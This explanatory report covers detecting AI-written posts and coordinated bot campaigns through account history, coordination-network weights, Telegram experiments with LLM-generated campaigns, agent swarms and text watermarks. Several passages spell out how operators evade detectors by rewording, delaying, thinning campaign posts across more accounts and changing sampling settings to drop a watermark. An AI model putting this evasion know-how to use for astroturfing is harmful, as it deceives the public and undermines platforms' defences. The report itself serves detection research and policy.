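An early registration date is weak evidence that an account has a human owner. An operator can't change the date on which a platform registered an account, but can buy an old account. *The Rise of Social Botnets*, from 2016, describes buying 1,000 Twitter accounts for $57. That price is a decade old, and established accounts may well cost more.

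The account's history is more informative. An account that posts nothing for six years and then publishes 40 replies a day, or that changes its subject, language and usual posting hours in the same week, may have a new operator. Kumarage and colleagues search timelines for abrupt changes of style, and their method could be extended to cover these changes.

Giving an account a convincing daily rhythm over many months takes time. Programming it to stop posting for eight hours a day is trivial, and adding weekends, holidays and the occasional late night is only slightly harder. But an operator who needs 500 convincing accounts for a vote next week can't give them six months of history by then. Patient operators and sellers can prepare accounts in advance, so the need for a long history delays operators more than it stops them.

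Reactions to events used to be harder to automate. A football supporter posts within minutes of a goal, but an account working through a queue of prepared messages doesn't react to it. An agent with access to live news or a live feed can. *BotVerse* (Allegrini and Spognardi, 2026) simulates accounts that follow human-like daily patterns and draw on live content from Bluesky. The accounts interact only with one another, so the paper doesn't show that they would fool a real platform, but it does show that software exists for imitating daily patterns and using live content.

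A long, consistent posting history is probably the hardest of these signals to fake, because it takes months to build unless someone buys an account that already has one. But it is weak evidence of who writes the posts, since a real person with a ten-year-old account may publish only pasted chatbot replies.

### Adding account data to text

Detectors that judge whole accounts existed long before chatbots. The fox8 botnet, found on Twitter in 2023, is an early example of how language models affected them. Yang and Menczer (2023), in *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, found it by searching for "as an ai language model", a phrase ChatGPT often used when refusing a request. Some accounts that had posted the phrase also linked to three suspicious websites, which led the researchers to 1,140 accounts. Most were more than seven years old. They mixed original tweets, replies and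 retweets, and many posted stolen selfies.

The bot detector Botometer scored accounts from 0 to 5 using more than 1,000 features of their profiles, content and networks. At a threshold of 2.5, it flagged almost none of the fox8 accounts. Its developers had trained it before ChatGPT's release, and each account looked ordinary when examined alone, though the links between the accounts were much more revealing.

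Yang and Menczer then averaged the scores that OpenAI's text classifier, since withdrawn, gave to each account's tweets. The bots averaged 57.7 and the human accounts 48.6, and the best threshold gave an F1 score of 0.84. The human accounts' averages varied far more than the bots' did. If the averages in both groups are normally distributed, that threshold would catch about 97% of the bots but would also wrongly flag about a third of the human accounts, which is consistent with the F1 score.

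The same threshold failed on a random sample of Twitter accounts, flagging 815 of 1,986 (41%). Yang and Menczer checked the 250 highest-scoring accounts by hand and found only a few that looked suspicious. Many false alarms had one or two very short tweets, and both "thank you" and "amen" scored above 60.

*TRACE-Bot* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) combines three kinds of evidence about an account. The first is profile data, such as the name, biography, follower counts and settings. The second is the order of its activity, written as a string of letters, with O for an original tweet, R for a retweet and P for a reply. A repetitive string such as ORPORPORP compresses into less space than a varied one, so the compressed length measures how mechanical the account's habits are. The third is a set of scores from two existing text detectors, including Fast-DetectGPT. Neural networks use all three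 to classify the account.

They tested the system on fox8 and on BotSim-24, a dataset of 1,906 simulated bots driven by language models and 1,000 human accounts. They also tested existing bot detectors, including SEBot, BotMoE, LMBot, CACL and BotDGT. The table shows accuracy.

| Detector | fox8 | BotSim-24 |
|---|---|---|
| TRACE-Bot | 98.5% | 97.5% |
| CACL | 98.0% | 97.0% |
| SEBot | 93.4% | 60.0% |
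| BotMoE | 93.2% | 66.3% |
| LMBot | 89.7% | 48.5% |
| BotDGT | 55.8% | 84.2% |

Most of the older detectors lost a lot of accuracy on the simulated bots, though CACL lost very little and BotDGT improved. Language models drive the accounts in both datasets, so the drop can't show how much of the difficulty comes from the models. The detectors may have lost accuracy because the simulation differs from the kind of network they were designed for.

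TRACE-Bot's scores call for similar caution. When Wang and colleagues retrained it on profile data alone, it did as well as the full system or better.

| Evidence used | fox8 | BotSim-24 |
|---|---|---|
| All three kinds | 98.5% | 97.5% |
| Profile data only | 98.5% | 99.0% |
| Order of activity only | 88.2% | 55.0% |
| Text-detector scores only | 82.2% | 79.5% |

Profiles are probably not the best defence against language models, since anyone can edit a biography. Their strong results probably come from how researchers assembled the datasets. The fox8 bots belonged to one operation, and most had profiles about cryptocurrency. Yang and Menczer took their human accounts from collections made years earlier, so the classifier could also have learned to separate 2017 data from 2023 data. Wang and colleagues split the accounts at random, which put members of the same botnet in both the training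 and test sets. TRACE-Bot's score of 98.5% therefore shows that it can recognise other fox8 accounts, but not that it would recognise a new botnet.

TRACE-Bot's reported scores imply that it wrongly flagged 4 of 228 human accounts on fox8 and 9 of 200 on BotSim-24. At the BotSim-24 rate, nearly half of all flags would be wrong on a platform where 5% of accounts were bots.

Combining text and behaviour can still help if the two methods produce different errors. In the earlier example of a million posts, 0.5% of them machine-written, the text detector produced 3,500 correct flags and 9,950 false ones. Suppose the platform now flags a post only if the account's timing is also suspiciously regular, as it is for 40% of the accounts behind the machine-written posts and 5% of the others (both figures are invented). That leaves 1,400 correct flags and about 500 false ones. The share of flags that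 are wrong falls from 74% to 26%, but the platform catches only 28% of machine-written posts instead of 70%.

This calculation assumes that people whose writing looks machine-made are no more likely than others to post on a schedule. A shop owner who writes polished announcements and queues them in a scheduling app doesn't fit that assumption, because both signals suggest a bot even though the owner didn't use a language model.

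## Links between accounts and coordinated campaigns

An operator with 500 accounts can give each one a believable profile and irregular posting times, but the accounts will still resemble one another because they have to push the same message. Coordination detection looks for this resemblance, so it can work even when each account looks ordinary by itself, as the fox8 bots did.

Journalists have found coordinated groups of accounts in ordinary comment sections. In *Manufactured debate*, Wackenreuther, Katzlinger and colleagues (2026) examined at least 17.5 million comments from April 2025 to March 2026 on the Instagram and Facebook accounts of nine European news outlets. They found hate speech from bots, political campaigns and commercial spam. Iran attracted more coordinated activity than any other topic.

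### From matching posts to a suspicious group

The usual method for finding coordinated accounts starts with an action that two accounts can share, such as publishing the same text, linking to the same page, posting in the same minute or making the same point in different words. A program counts how often each pair of accounts shares the action and adjusts for how much they post. It then connects similar accounts in a network, removes the weak connections and looks for clusters in what remains.

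The adjustment matters because two busy news accounts will publish many similar posts simply by covering the same events. A common formula divides the number of matches, c, by the square root of the product of the two accounts' post counts:

weight = c / √(n₁n₂)

The accounts in this table are invented.

| Pair | Posts by each | Matches | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| News A and News B | 900 and 400 | 60 | 60/600 = 0.10 |
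| News A and a fan page | 900 and 100 | 3 | 3/300 = 0.01 |
| Bot 1 and Bot 2 | 50 and 50 | 12 | 12/50 = 0.24 |
| Bot 1 and Bot 3 | 50 and 72 | 15 | 15/60 = 0.25 |
| Bot 2 and Bot 3 | 50 and 72 | 9 | 9/60 = 0.15 |

The two news accounts have four times as many matches as any pair of bots, but the bots' ties have higher weights because the bots share a much larger part of their output. An account's score is the sum of its ties, which is 0.49 for Bot 1 and 0.11 for News A. In *TeleTwin*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) add up only the five strongest ties. In their first tests, without the adjustment, large real news channels ranked above the accounts they were trying to find.

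The program also needs a rule for what counts as a match, such as "the same link within an hour". *Coordinated Information Campaigns on Social Media* (2023) calls such fixed limits somewhat artificial and easy to bypass, since an operator who guesses the limit can wait a little longer. Some researchers use a relative cut-off instead. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (Di Marco, Cinelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a dataset of 11.3 million tweets about Britain's 2019 general election, in which users counted as coordinated if their similarity score with another user was in the top 1%. A relative cut-off adapts to each dataset, but it always links some accounts, even if the data contain no campaign.

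### Campaigns hidden among real Telegram channels

Researchers rarely know which accounts are working together, so they often test their methods on accounts that platforms have suspended. This favours the kinds of campaign that platforms already know how to find. Antonakaki and Ioannidis instead created campaigns with known members. They collected 1.07 million messages in English and Russian from 195 public channels on Telegram, a messaging service where channels broadcast to subscribers. The messages date from March to August 2025, and about a fifth concern the conflicts between Israel and Gaza and between Israel and Iran. The researchers then added invented channels to the dataset, without publishing anything on Telegram.

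Antonakaki and Ioannidis generated campaigns of 5, 10 or 20 channels, using Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen2.5-72B to write the posts. Each channel borrowed the voice of a real channel and published ten ordinary news posts a day as cover. It also published four posts a day, or one in the quietest campaigns, pushing a fictional story, such as a claim that an invented relief group was diverting aid convoys. The channels in a campaign either copied the same text, reworded it, wrote half the versions in Russian, or restated the claim in their own borrowed voices. They posted either within five minutes of one another or over six hours. The researchers tried 20 combinations of these settings and generated each one three times.

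They tested five ways of matching posts:

- identical text within an hour
- the same link within an hour
- posting in the same two-minute slots more often than the channels' activity would predict
- similar words and two-word phrases within six hours
- similar meaning within six hours.

The last test represents each post's meaning as a list of numbers, as Pagan and colleagues did with replies, and puts an English post and its Russian translation close together. The program compares two lists, a and b, by their cosine similarity:

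similarity = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + …) / (length of a × length of b)

The length of a list is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. The lists (3, 4) and (4, 3) both have length 5, so their similarity is (3×4 + 4×3)/(5×5), or 0.96. Real lists have hundreds of numbers. Two posts matched if their similarity was at least 0.85.

The table gives each test's AUROC for separating campaign channels from real ones, with ten channels per campaign. The last three campaigns used vague rumours without distinctive names.

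| Campaign | Identical text | Same link | Same minutes | Similar words | Similar meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied, within five minutes | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Reworded, within five minutes | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| Reworded, over six hours | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| Half in Russian, over six hours | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Reworded, over six hours, with a shared link | 0.45 | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
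| Reworded, vague rumour, over six hours | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.74 | 1.00 |
| Reworded, vague rumour, one post a day | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| Own voices, vague rumour, one post a day | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.87 | 0.87 |

Across all 20 combinations, the identical-text test fell from a perfect score on copied posts to between 0.36 and 0.53 once the channels reworded them. Some scores are below 0.5 because a few real channels publish identical posts and so rank above campaign channels that don't. The timing test fell from 0.95–0.97 to 0.42–0.54 when the channels spread their posts over six hours, and the link test was useless when the posts had no shared link. An operator with a language model can reword posts, delay them and leave out the link with almost no effort.

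The test for similarity of meaning was much harder to evade. It scored 1.00 on every campaign with four posts a day, whatever the style, language, timing or size. This slightly overstates how well the method works, because the test compared posts up to six hours apart and the experiment never delayed a version of a campaign post by more than six hours. An operator who spread the versions over two days would probably escape the test, and a wider window would match more ordinary posts about the same news.

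### Why quiet campaigns escape

At one campaign post a day, the similarity-of-meaning test still had an AUROC of 0.94 for reworded posts and 0.87 for posts in the channels' own voices. However, an analyst who reviewed the ten highest-ranked channels would have found just one campaign channel when the posts were reworded. When the posts were in the channels' own voices, the ten contained a third of a campaign channel on average, slightly fewer than ten channels chosen at random would contain. An AUROC of 0.94 means that about 12 of the 195 real channels rank above a typical campaign channel, which is enough to fill the top ten places.

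The weight formula explains most of this. Suppose that only versions of the same campaign post match one another. At four campaign posts and ten cover posts a day, any two campaign channels have a weight of 4/14, or 0.29, and five such ties give a score of 1.43. At one campaign post a day, the weight is 1/11, or 0.09, and the score is 0.45. In the first week of July, the real channels that Antonakaki and Ioannidis measured had a median score of 0.14, and one in ten scored above 0.44. Channels with four campaign posts a day therefore score far above almost every real channel. Channels with one a day score higher than about 90% of real channels, which would give an AUROC of about 0.90, between the two measured values.

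The channels evaded detection by hiding one campaign post among ten ordinary ones. Vague rumours were not the main problem, because the test also scored 1.00 on them at four posts a day.

### Mistakes that fall on particular communities

A platform could lower its threshold to catch quiet campaigns. When Antonakaki and Ioannidis set the threshold to catch 80% of the campaign channels, the similarity-of-meaning test wrongly flagged at most 0.3% of real channels for any campaign with four posts a day. For the quiet campaign written in the channels' own voices, it wrongly flagged 16.6%, or about 32 real channels for eight campaign channels, so four in five flags would be wrong.

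The errors also varied widely between groups of channels. The test flagged 30% of the channels with an alternative view of geopolitics, 29% of the aggregators that relay publicly available reports about the war, and 27% of the channels aligned with Iran. It flagged 16% of the pro-Russian channels, 2% of the Palestinian and Arab ones and none of the Israeli ones. The similar-words test made its mistakes on different groups. During the war between Iran and Israel in June 2025, it flagged 62.5% of the Israeli channels and 56% of the aggregators, but 8% of the Palestinian and Arab channels.

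Some of these groups are tiny, and 62.5% of the Israeli channels is only five out of eight. Antonakaki and Ioannidis had few Israeli channels because the large Israeli outlets on Telegram publish in Hebrew. The general explanation is still convincing. Aggregators copy the same news agencies and state-aligned outlets repeat one another, so their posts resemble one another without any secret campaign. A low threshold would therefore tend to flag the communities that most often repeat the same sources. Antonakaki and Ioannidis recommend that anyone using such a detector measure its errors separately for each community.

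### A background written by one model

Antonakaki and Ioannidis also simulated the Telegram channels to see whether campaigns would stand out among machine-written posts. They used Qwen2.5-72B to simulate 100 real channels, based on each channel's description, past posts and usual activity. In each session the model received up to 12 recent messages and chose what to write or forward. For another 20 channels, all official bodies or state media, the simulation replayed the real messages.

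The simulation's daily volume of posts about the conflict had a correlation of 0.86 with the real volume, against 0.64 for a simple statistical model. On the first day of the June war, the simulation more than doubled its posts about the conflict, although nobody had told the model that a war had begun. The real volume rose more than tenfold. The simulated text was easy to recognise, as a classifier trained on simulated and real posts from the same channels separated the two with an AUROC of 0.96.

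None of the coordination tests reliably detected campaigns run inside this simulation. The similarity-of-meaning test, which had perfectly identified the same reworded campaign among real channels, scored 0.57 to 0.61. At a threshold that caught 80% of campaign channels, it also flagged 62 to 72 of the 120 others. The identical-text, link and timing tests did no better than guessing.

The main reason is that the simulated channels resembled one another far more than real ones do. With no campaign present, the median score was 0.14 for the real channels and 6.1 for their simulated versions, about 40 times higher. If each post matched at most one post in any other channel, no score could exceed 5, so a typical simulated channel must have published posts that matched several in another channel. The simulated channels were all reacting to the same headlines in the style of the same model.

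The campaign channels in the simulation also published more cover, an average of 45.5 ordinary posts a day instead of ten. By the same calculation as before, the campaign would score about 0.40, which would hardly stand out among the real channels either. So the failure has two causes, and the experiment can't show how much of it the uniform background would have produced alone. This doesn't affect the 40-fold difference, because Antonakaki and Ioannidis measured it on ordinary channels.

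Simulated channels that followed the campaign also began repeating its claims. In the two runs of one reworded campaign, they published 46 and 31 posts that restated a campaign story within a day of seeing it. When no ordinary channel followed the campaign, none published such posts. The channels that repeated the story made up about a sixth of those that the similarity-of-meaning test wrongly flagged. On a real platform, people persuaded by a campaign would run a similar risk of being wrongly flagged, since they sincerely make the same point.

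These results matter for real platforms because people are writing more of their ordinary posts with AI, and a campaign stands out only when other people's posts differ from one another. A change smaller than 40-fold could hide one. In the calculation above, a loud campaign scored 1.43, about ten times the median for real channels. If all real scores tripled, one real channel in ten would score nearly as high as the campaign, though the campaign's score would probably rise somewhat too, because its cover posts would match more of the other posts.

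Real posts are unlikely to become as uniform as the simulated ones, because people use several companies' models, follow different sources and have opinions of their own. Sourati and colleagues found that AI writing tools make styles more alike but leave the meaning largely intact, and meaning is what the similarity-of-meaning test compares. Someone who asks a model to tidy up a complaint about a late train therefore adds little to the problem. But people who ask a model for "a comment on this article", without giving an opinion, all get whatever it usually says about that article. How much detection suffers probably depends on how many people post this way.

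### Counting flagged posts by user, time and topic

Another approach runs a text detector on posts and looks for clusters of flagged ones. Grimme (2026), in *Tracing artificial campaigns in social media streams*, inserted messages written by GPT models into real streams of posts and compared several detectors, of which RoBERTa did best. The method then groups the detector's results by user, time window and topic, so a burst of suspicious posts about one subject can stand out even if no single flag is reliable. The method found clear patterns in the synthetic campaigns. In posts about the 2024 US presidential election, it found increasing amounts of AI-written content and coordinated activity across users, time windows and emerging topics.

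The method can't be much better than the detector that supplies its flags. Suppose a topic receives 1,000 posts a day and the detector wrongly flags 1% of human posts. The table shows results for a detector that catches 70% of machine-written posts and for one that catches 12.9%. The lower figure is the share that the RoBERTa detector of Dawkins and colleagues caught when the posts came from a version of GPT-4o fine-tuned on tweets.

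| Campaign posts among the 1,000 | Share caught | Campaign posts flagged | Human posts flagged | All flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 50 | 70% | 35 | 9.5 | 44.5 |
| 50 | 12.9% | 6.5 | 9.5 | 16 |
| 300 | 12.9% | 38.7 | 7 | 45.7 |

With no campaign, the number of flags would vary by about three from day to day. A day with 45 flags would be extremely unusual, but 16 or more would occur by chance on about one day in 20. A platform watching 100 topics would therefore see about five false alarms a day at the 16-flag threshold. A campaign using the adapted model needs to be six times as large to produce the same signal. This fits an earlier finding in *Lost in Transformation* (Grimme, 2023) that when message classifiers are unreliable, campaigns remain detectable only if operators post a lot of artificial content at once.

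The calculation also assumes that the detector has the same error rate on every topic, which is doubtful because Dutta and colleagues found uneven error rates. If the false-positive rate on one topic were 4.5% instead of 1%, that topic would produce 45 flags a day with no campaign. Comparing a topic with its own past helps, but a new topic has little past to compare with, and campaigns tend to exploit new topics.

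The finding about the election is plausible, since AI use was growing quickly in 2024. But real posts aren't labeled as human or AI-written, and a rising share of flagged posts could also come from changes in how people write. Many unrelated people polishing their comments with AI on the night of a debate would produce a burst of flagged posts on one topic. Calling the flagged accounts a campaign requires evidence of some other connection between them, such as shared links or a history of posting together.

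*Exposing Cross-Platform Coordinated Inauthentic Activity* (2024), which covers the months before the same election, works in the opposite order. It first identifies coordinated accounts from their behaviour, then runs an AI-text detector on the content they promote. On a validation set, 87% to 97% of the detector's flags were correct. The study accepted more missed AI texts in exchange for fewer false flags. This order is safer because, if the detector misses a new model's posts, the study will underestimate the use of AI but still find the campaign.

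### What a coordinated group can and can't prove

Coordinated accounts can belong to real people who write their own posts. Di Marco and colleagues distinguish coordinated behaviour, meaning unusually similar actions, from coordinated inauthentic behaviour, which also involves deception such as fake accounts. They could apply only the first label to the British election tweets because they couldn't tell from the data whether the accounts were genuine. Fans, activists and health campaigns also post similar messages together. Network analysis can find accounts that repeatedly share similar content at the same time, but this doesn't prove that their owners intend to manipulate anyone (Weizenbaum Institute, *Are we being manipulated?*, 2026).

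A coordinated group doesn't necessarily have much influence. Di Marco and colleagues found that coordinated accounts had little effect on how tweets spread in the British election. Results varied widely among state-backed campaigns that a platform had identified. In some, the accounts were as well placed to spread messages as the most central users.

Linking accounts into a group helps a platform judge whether a model wrote their posts, mainly by giving it grounds to pool replies from accounts that have published very few. Pooled replies from one campaign provide less evidence than the same number of independent replies, because rewordings of the same message will often mislead the detector in the same way.

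### Whether AI agents can hide their coordination

Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) argue in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* that AI agents will make coordination much harder to see. They define a swarm as a set of AI-controlled accounts that keep their own identities and memories and pursue a shared goal while varying their tone and content. The accounts adapt to people's reactions with little human supervision. Accounts with different slang, profiles and posting rhythms can avoid the similarities that detectors usually look for. The researchers describe this partly as a forecast, but the results on Telegram support their claims about wording and timing.

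However, in the same results, the similarity-of-meaning test still detected the campaign at four posts a day when each channel restated the claim in its own voice. Agents can vary almost everything about a message except its point, because changing the point would make it a different campaign.

Older research gives two reasons why fake grassroots campaigns are easy to spot. *Coordination patterns reveal online political astroturfing across the world* found similar patterns in campaigns on several continents and attributes them partly to hired workers, who don't care about the cause and so spend little time giving each account a distinct personality. The other reason is that any information campaign has to coordinate its message. With language models, creating distinct personalities no longer depends on a worker's motivation, but campaigns still have to coordinate their messages.

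Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, tested what agents do when nobody tells them how to cooperate. They built a simulated social network of 50 agents and told ten of them to promote a political candidate and a hashtag. Of the other 40, half were sympathetic to the campaign and half opposed. In the first set-up, the ten campaign agents knew only their goal. In the second, they also knew who their teammates were, and in the third they met every five rounds to agree on a strategy. Each simulation ran for 50 rounds, and the researchers repeated each set-up three times.

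| | Goal only | Teammates known | Joint planning | Ordinary agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of re-shares that went to teammates' posts | 82% | 96% | 94% | – |
| Similarity in meaning between posts | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.61–0.63 |
| Overlap in the posts they re-shared | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.11 |

If the campaign agents had re-shared other agents' posts at random, only about 18% of their re-shares would have gone to teammates. Telling them who their teammates were produced almost as much coordination as letting them plan together. In the planning sessions, they proposed boosting one another's successful posts and using common key phrases, both of which coordination detection looks for.

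Much of the campaign agents' similarity must come from their shared task, since it was already 0.89 when they knew only their goal. Comparing them with all the ordinary agents also exaggerates the contrast if that group mixes the candidate's supporters and opponents, because genuine supporters would resemble one another too. Orlando and colleagues already knew which agents were in the campaign and measured their behavior, rather than running a detector to find them.

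The two papers are compatible, because Schroeder and colleagues describe what a careful operator could build, and Orlando and colleagues show what agents do when they are not told to hide. An operator could tell agents not to re-share one another's posts, but this would probably reduce the campaign's reach. In the simulation, each campaign post received an average of 0.75 re-shares from ordinary agents when the campaign agents knew only their goal, and 1.19 when they planned together. The ordinary agents were also language models, so the gain may not be the same size with people.

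Schroeder and colleagues recommend that platforms monitor live traffic continuously for unusual coordination and open the results to public audit. They aim to make campaigns more expensive and more likely to be discovered. They don't expect this to stop every campaign, since operators could train swarms to imitate real grassroots movements.

An easier option for the operator is to use more accounts and have each one publish fewer campaign posts. Forty channels that each publish one campaign post a day produce as many as ten channels that each publish four. With ten cover posts a day, each of the forty would still score about 0.45 on the five-strongest-ties measure, because that measure ignores the other 34 ties. Adding up all 39 ties would give about 3.5 and make the group much easier to detect, but it would also raise the scores of large news channels, which have weak ties to almost every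 channel. Antonakaki and Ioannidis tested quiet campaigns with only ten channels, so it is still unclear whether a detector that looks for large, loosely connected groups could find one without also flagging the news channels.

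## Watermarks, provider records and proof that a person is posting

An operator can reword posts, vary their timing and spread them over more accounts. The company that runs the model can leave evidence that is harder to change by building a watermark into the text, keeping a copy of everything the model writes, or attaching a signed record to a file. A platform can also check whether a person is behind an account, whatever its posts look like.

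### How a text watermark works

To watermark text, the software picks each token using numbers computed from a secret key and the few words before it, instead of random numbers. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) compares this to playing a board game with the digits of pi instead of dice. The moves look random to the players, but anyone who knows the digits can check afterwards whether the moves match them.

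Google DeepMind's method, SynthID-Text, uses a tournament to choose each token, as Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026) explain in *Watermarks Without Verification*. In the earlier toy example, a model continues "So long and thanks for" with "all" (probability 0.44), "the" (0.33), "your" (0.15) or "that" (0.08). The software first draws several candidates according to these probabilities, such as "all", "the", "all" and "your". It then uses the key and the preceding words to give each token a score of 0 or 1 for each round of the tournament.

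| Token | Score in round 1 | Score in round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| "all" | 0 | 1 |
| "the" | 1 | 0 |
| "your" | 1 | 1 |

In round 1, "the" beats "all" in one match and "your" beats "all" in the other. In round 2, "your" beats "the", so the model writes "So long and thanks for your". A coin flip settles any tie.

The detector needs the key and the text, but not the model. It recomputes every token's scores, such as the 1 that "Your" scored in both rounds, and averages them. A person who doesn't know the key picks high-scoring and low-scoring words equally often, so human text averages about 0.5, while watermarked text averages higher.

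Real systems use more rounds. *More Haste, Less Speed* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used 30. Drawing candidates for that many rounds would require more than a billion per token, so the software instead calculates how each round changes the probabilities.

With a different key, "all" might have won. Averaged over all possible keys, each token wins with exactly its original probability, so the watermark doesn't make any single reply more or less likely. This is the non-distorting setting. A distorting one gives a stronger signal but changes the probabilities.

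### Human-like writing and predictable writing

A watermark does not become harder to detect as models write more like people, because its detector doesn't compare human style with machine style. Total variation distance limits detection only for someone without the key. Even if a model wrote each possible reply exactly as often as people do, the holder of the key could still find the watermark.

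A watermark detector doesn't go out of date when a company releases a new model, as long as the company keeps the same method and key. Fine-tuning doesn't necessarily remove the watermark either, because the company can add it as its software picks each word. An operator who fine-tunes GPT-4o on tweets, for example, still runs it on OpenAI's computers, so OpenAI could watermark the output.

The watermark does depend on the model having a choice. Chen and colleagues give a formula for the average score of the winning token in one round of SynthID-Text:

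average score = 3/4 − 1/4 × (sum of the squared probabilities of all tokens)

The sum is the chance that two random candidates are the same token. If they are, the match has no effect and the winner scores 1 half the time. If they differ, the winner scores 1 three times in four, because only one of the two needs to score 1. In the toy example the average is 0.67, compared with 0.5 for unmarked text. At a temperature of 0.1, "all" has a probability of 0.95 and the average falls to 0.53, which leaves almost nothing to detect. Each round also narrows the choice for the next one, so later rounds add less.

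Better models could therefore weaken watermarks by predicting the next word with more certainty. In *Watermark under Fire*, Liang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that most watermarks were slightly harder to detect in text by Llama 3 than in text by OPT-1.3B, a small older model. On the same test passages, Llama 3 had a perplexity of about 6 and OPT about 12. If models instead wrote with as much variety as people do, watermarks would probably get stronger.

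### Detection rates by length

Nemecek and colleagues tested the open-source version of SynthID-Text, in its non-distorting setting, on two open-weight models answering 500 open-ended questions. Chen and colleagues tested the same method on two other small models writing passages based on general web text.

| Test | Length in tokens | Human texts wrongly flagged | Marked texts caught |
|---|---|---|---|
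| Nemecek and colleagues | 200 | 1% | 39% |
| Nemecek and colleagues | 400 | 1% | 56–59% |
| Chen and colleagues | 150 | 0.1% | 73–75% |
| Chen and colleagues | 250 | 0.1% | 92–94% |

The second test found far more watermarks in shorter texts, despite a stricter threshold. This is probably because a chat model's answers to questions tend to be more predictable than open-ended web prose, though the software settings may also have differed.

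All these texts are much longer than a tweet. An English token averages about four characters, so a 280-character tweet has about 70 tokens and a 150-character reply about 40. If the evidence grows with the square root of the length, the first test implies that a detector would catch about 8% of 40-token replies at a 1% false-positive rate, and the second implies about 35%. These are rough extrapolations, and the 8% figure is probably a little low, because detection in the first test improved more slowly with length than the square-root rule predicts.

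Suppose a platform receives a million posts, 5% of them written by a model with a watermark. A detector with a 1% false-positive rate would wrongly flag 9,500 human-written posts. It would correctly flag 4,000 posts if it catches 8% of the machine-written ones, or 17,500 if it catches 35%.

Pooling an account's posts should work better for detecting watermarks than for detecting AI style. A person's stable writing habits can cause the same style error in post after post, and averaging can't remove it. But nobody habitually picks the words that a secret key favours, so watermark errors in different posts are close to independent. The detector must count repeated phrases only once, because the same words in the same context always get the same score. Five 40-token replies would then provide about as much evidence as one 200-token text, or slightly less if the detector can't score the opening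 words of each reply.

### What a stronger signal costs

Some watermarks work on much shorter texts. Liang and colleagues found that two methods caught 100% of texts with only 20 tokens at a 1% false-positive rate, while another caught about 50%. One of the two goes back to a proposal by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. The key gives each token a number r between 0 and 1, and the software picks the token with the highest value of:

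r^(1/p)

Here p is the token's probability. The numbers r in this table are invented.

| Token | p | r | r^(1/p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "all" | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| "the" | 0.33 | 0.90 | 0.73 |
| "your" | 0.15 | 0.95 | 0.71 |
| "that" | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.00 |

The software picks "the". The chosen token usually has a high r, which a detector with the key can check. The detector adds up −ln(1 − r) over the tokens. This value averages 1 per token in unmarked text, and for "the" it is 2.3.

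The key and the preceding words fully determine the choice, which makes the signal strong but also means that the same prompt can produce the same reply every time. Companies can avoid this by varying the starting point. Otherwise, people who ask for ten different slogans would notice the repetition. Liang and colleagues also found that these two methods preserved the original text less well. Their measures compare marked text with unmarked text, so a low score may mean that the wording is different without being worse.

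The result of 100% at 20 tokens comes from OPT-1.3B, whose unpredictable writing gives a watermark many word choices to influence. Detecting a watermark in a current chat model's writing would probably require longer texts.

The milder setting that providers report using barely affects the quality of prose. In Nemecek and colleagues' test, SynthID-Text changed the perplexity of prose by 0.3%, and an AI judge preferred the watermarked answers 50 to 52% of the time. On programming problems, one model's success rate fell from 63.8% to 60.7%, and the other's didn't fall. The detector could hardly find the watermark in code, with AUROCs of 0.55 and 0.57.

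### What EU law requires

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, requires providers of generative AI systems to mark the audio, images, video and text their systems produce in a form that software can read, and to make that output detectable as AI-generated. According to the European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), a provider that marks its output but offers no means of detection does not comply.

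The guidelines exempt very short outputs, such as single words, image captions and labels on buttons. They set no word limit, but a reply of two full sentences doesn't fit these examples well, so the duty to mark text probably covers most machine-written posts. But the law requires marks to be effective and robust only as far as is technically feasible, so a provider may comply even if its mark is too faint to detect in one tweet. The European Commission's *Prima bozza del Codice di condotta sulla trasparenza* (2025), the first draft of a related code of practice, listed very short texts as an unsolved case because marking them would reduce their quality.

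Light editing is also exempt. A model that corrects grammar, makes minor improvements to style or translates a text does not have to mark the result, but one that changes the text's style and meaning does. Many posts that people polish with AI will therefore not need a mark.

The AI Act does not require platforms to preserve the marks, though the European Commission strongly encourages them to. Organisations that publish AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest must label it, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. Astroturfing operators would presumably ignore this rule.

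The European Commission published the final version of the voluntary code of practice on 10 June 2026 (*Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*, 2026). About 190 organisations had signed by August, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google and Microsoft, according to Nemecek and colleagues. Signatories must usually offer a free tool for checking content, but the code lists watermark detection in ordinary text among the less reliable methods, according to the law firm PLMJ.

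### Claude and Gemini

Anthropic announced in August 2026 that new Claude models would watermark their text with a version of SynthID-Text. The watermark applies worldwide because Anthropic has no lasting way to limit it to Europe. By December, Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* listed support for all the newest models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, and for several older ones. Six older models may not carry the mark reliably if the user changes sampling settings such as the temperature, so an operator with direct access to one of them could lose the watermark by changing a single setting.

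Claude's text detector is still in private preview. Regulators, news organisations, fact-checkers, researchers and some other groups can apply for access, and Anthropic plans to widen it over time. For now, ordinary readers can't use the detector to check whether Claude wrote a reply. This seems to conflict with the guidelines, under which the means of detection should be available to anyone who might see the content, although Anthropic describes its access rules as consistent with the code. Anthropic also warns that very short passages may not contain enough text for a reliable result.

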